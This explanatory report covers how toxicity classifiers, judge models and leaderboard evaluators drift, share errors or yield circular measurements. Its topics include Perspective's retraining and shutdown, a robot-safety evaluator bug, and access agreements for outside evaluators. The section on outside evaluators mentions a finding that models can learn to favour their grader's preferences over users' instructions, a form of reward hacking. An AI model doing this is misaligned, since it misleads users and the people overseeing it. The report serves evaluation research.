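Jigsaw retrained Perspective often but gave users no way to request an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned there that it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 prompts were toxic according to the scores published in 2020, but only 11,676 were toxic when rescored in February 2023. They call this a 49% reduction, although the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the other direction.

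Many of these changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for some prompts with strong profanity rose, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89. The newer version was probably better on such texts, but it was a different classifier, so its scores were not directly comparable with older ones.

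HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark, scored each model when it joined, so changes to the classifier could make the models' toxicity scores incomparable. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places.

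Rescoring only part of a test can also mislead. Researchers usually kept the published labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and scored only their own model's continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic this way than when the prompts were rescored too. Suppose, for example, that the toxic group has 20 prompts, 10 with continuations that average 0.8 and 10 with continuations that average 0.4, and the non-toxic group has 80 prompts with continuations that average 0.2. If a new version of the classifier relabels the second 10 prompts as non-toxic, the toxic group's average rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the non-toxic group's from 0.20 to 0.22, although no continuation's score has changed.

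Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether a measurement is circular. A team that filtered its data with Perspective in 2020 and scored its model with it in 2023 used two related classifiers with the same name. To find out how they differed, the team would have to score the old documents again.

### What an archive of scores can preserve

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and rules out direct migration support. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. After that date, nobody will be able to score a new model on RealToxicityPrompts in the standard way or check an old score.

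Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 to preserve as many of its scores as they could. They obtained scores for 5.9 million of the 6.2 million texts. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive holds an identifier, the scores for six attributes and the time of the query. Users have to use the query time in place of a version number because Perspective never published one. The archive leaves out the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets.

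The archive gives developers of future classifiers a fixed point of comparison. They can score the same texts with a new classifier and, where a dataset has trustworthy human labels, count how often it makes the same mistakes as Perspective. Almost a third of the archive's records come from Civil Comments.

The archive of Perspective scores can't score a new model's outputs, so it can't extend the published comparisons between models. It also can't reproduce the 2021 experiments, because its scores come from the 2026 version. Some texts from social media may disappear, leaving scores without the texts they describe. A developer could train a new classifier to imitate the archived scores, but it would tend to repeat Perspective's errors and add some of its own. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison.

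### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues draw on Perspective's failures to derive ten requirements for any replacement, five technical and five about governance. The most basic technical requirement is reproducibility. Every evaluation should record its model, dataset and metric, and refer to a fixed version that others can cite. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, already works this way. When contributors make a change that breaks comparability with earlier results, they raise the test's version number, record the date and describe the change.

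For a classifier's scores to be valid, its makers need to document what it is meant to measure, the conditions under which it works and the uses it doesn't cover. Perspective's makers were vague about what its toxicity score measures, and researchers used the score to study hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. One study cited by Hartmann and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. A fixed version number would have made that result repeatable, but it would not have made Perspective better at detecting incivility.

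Another technical requirement is that a classifier should take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. Its score should also reflect how much people agree about a text, and its makers should test it separately in each language. For example, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Independence, the first governance requirement, means that the classifier should be open source, no company should control it, and nobody should use it both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. A classifier can meet some of these demands and fail others. If a developer filters training data with a non-profit's open classifier and then evaluates the model with it, the measurement is circular. A company can change or shut down its closed classifier, but that classifier can still give a non-circular measurement if neither it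 nor a related classifier has shaped the model.

The remaining governance requirements are openness to audit, a definition of toxicity agreed with the communities most affected, continuous checks by outsiders, with published results, and funding from several institutions. Some of these requirements conflict with privacy, since information about speakers and annotators is personal data. Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested a system built to these requirements or estimated what one would cost.

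They assess the existing alternatives and conclude that none meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify measures toxicity as Jigsaw defined it and covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change under the same name. Users would then depend on OpenAI in the same way they depended on Perspective.

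Llama Guard and ShieldGemma do better because their weights are public and users can supply their own definition of harm in a prompt. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. This objection is weaker than the one to OpenAI's service, because a team can save the weights and publish its prompt so that others can repeat the measurement exactly, which even careful users of a closed service can't do.

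Shared governance would not by itself remove shared errors. Hartmann and colleagues point to MLCommons as a model because it is a non-profit with members from industry, universities and civil society. In 2022 it took over Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta, and kept it running after Meta's involvement ended. But Llama Guard 3 already follows the MLCommons list of hazards, and classifiers built on the same list all miss whatever it leaves out. Hartmann and colleagues therefore favour several classifiers for specific constructs over a single successor to Perspective.

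### Freezing a classifier or updating it

A frozen classifier keeps scores comparable, but it also keeps its mistakes, and it falls behind as people invent new slurs and coded insults. Updating it can repair those mistakes, but then a change in the score may come from the classifier instead of the model. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the scores from the old and new versions, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the old and new models. The change a developer sees is

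$$S_2(M_2)-S_1(M_1)=\big[S_2(M_2)-S_2(M_1)\big]+\big[S_2(M_1)-S_1(M_1)\big]$$

When both the model and the classifier change, the difference in flag rates combines the change in the model, as the new classifier measures it, with the effect of updating the classifier. Suppose the old classifier flagged 5% of the old model's outputs and the new classifier flags 2% of the new model's. If the new classifier flags 3% of the old model's outputs, two of the three percentage points of apparent improvement came from the classifier update. The developer can calculate this only if someone saved the old outputs.

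An update can also expose some of the errors in a circular measurement. In the earlier example, classifier A passed 100 harmful documents. Suppose 20 of them contain a coded insult that an updated version of A can detect. The new version will flag those 20 and still pass the other 80. If the developer deletes the 20 and runs the new version again, the measurement is as circular as it was before the update.

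Developers don't have to choose between freezing and updating if they can run both versions for a while. Each version scores the same outputs, and people read the texts on which the two disagree. With $n$ texts in total, if only the new version is right on $b$ of them and only the old version on $c$, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

To find out which of two classifier versions is better, people only need to label the texts on which they disagree, because on the rest both versions are right or both are wrong. If two versions agree as often as the two versions of Jev did, 10,000 texts would produce only about 70 to 180 disagreements. This comparison can't find harm that both versions miss, so random sampling is still necessary.

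Pozzobon and colleagues propose a routine check for public benchmarks that takes less work. The maintainers would keep a control set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, they would rescore every earlier model and mark or remove any result they can't update.

### A robot-safety leaderboard with two evaluators

Jiang's audit *Rewarding Success as Risk* (November 2026) shows that an update can reverse a comparison even when the evaluator is an ordinary program whose code anyone can read. The audit examined VLA-Arena, a leaderboard for models that control robots. The leaderboard's evaluator adds to a model's safety cost when, for example, the robot's gripper hits an obstacle or an object falls over, so a lower cost is supposed to mean a safer model.

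Jiang ran the evaluator on a robot that never moved. The older version reported that 87% of teapots had fallen, along with every object in another group of tests. The newer version reported no falls in 5,720 checks. The older version compared each object's position with an incorrect stored position. It also checked for falls only when the robot completed its task, so a more capable model received more false penalties.

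Jiang then scored the same recorded runs of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions.

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average safety cost, older evaluator | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average safety cost, newer evaluator | 1.1 | 15.3 |

For the same robot movements, the older version made SmolVLA look safer, and the newer one made π0 look much safer. When Jiang removed the older version's penalty for falls, the two models looked about equally safe.

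The maintainers labelled the update a "non-breaking change". Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 have scores that fit the older version. That doesn't prove the older version produced them, but nobody has rescored the entries, and the standard installation package still contains the faulty check.

The newer version hasn't been proven to measure safety either. It adds to the cost at every step where the gripper touches an obstacle, and the entire gap in the last row comes from runs where the robot failed. Jiang therefore treats neither ranking as a safety ranking. He recommends that every leaderboard entry name the exact evaluator version and include logs detailed enough for others to rescore it. He also recommends repeating the motionless-robot test after every change to the evaluator. For a toxicity classifier, the nearest equivalent would be a fixed set of plainly harmless texts, such as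 sentences about arthropods or football clubs.

Jiang found the cause because both versions of the code were public and the recorded runs could be replayed exactly. Pozzobon and colleagues showed that Perspective had changed, but could not determine why without access to the model.

### Outside evaluators and the developer's judge

An outside organisation has less reason than a developer to choose a flattering threshold or leave out a bad result. But if it uses the developer's judge model, its evaluation is still exposed to shared errors.

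Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers and the developer's judge passes 9,800 of them, including 50 harmful ones. An outside evaluator who runs the same judge on those answers will miss the same 50. An employee of the developer who reads a random 600 of the passed answers will find about three harmful ones and so learn more about the judge's misses than the outside evaluator, though the developer may not publish the finding.

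The risk is greater if the judge also supplied the reward. Apollo Research, a safety lab, has worked with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning. The lab's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises one finding from that work, that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users have instructed as training progresses. An outside evaluator using the same grader would tend to score that behaviour well.

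To avoid shared errors, an evaluator has to know which classifiers filtered the data and supplied the reward. Outsiders rarely have that information. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some evaluators access to internal records, which could let them find out.

### Whose graders the new agreements cover

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that meets the financial conditions could still grade outputs with Anthropic's judge, though relying on that judge might count as operational dependence.

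METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), still followed older terms. It shows how limited outside scrutiny can be when reviewers work only from a developer's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers were free to criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but if one of Anthropic's graders had missed something, they could not have found out from the report alone.

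OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of them. In the first stage, Apollo Research will receive training data, evaluation results, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and tools for its own tests. For its alignment assessment, METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The quoted passages don't mention whose graders either organisation will use.

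Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They may use some of their own tools and tests, but the announcement doesn't say whether those will include their own graders. They will also have a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, so they should be able to read a random sample of what OpenAI's graders passed, or rescore the transcripts with an unrelated judge.

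The terms described here don't specify whether evaluators will use their own graders, the developer's or a commercial model related to them. The closest any of these documents comes to an answer is a separate OpenAI page on external testing, which describes outside teams as applying "their own methods". Under that wording, an evaluator could still write its own test and have an OpenAI model grade the results.

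When evaluators publish results, they could name the grader they used, its version, the prompt and any role the grader had in training. Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce has promised to document the conditions it worked under. Confidentiality may still prevent this disclosure, since a developer may not want to reveal which classifiers it trains with.

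That has already happened with other kinds of evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions affected the support for them. A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not share the redacted material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".
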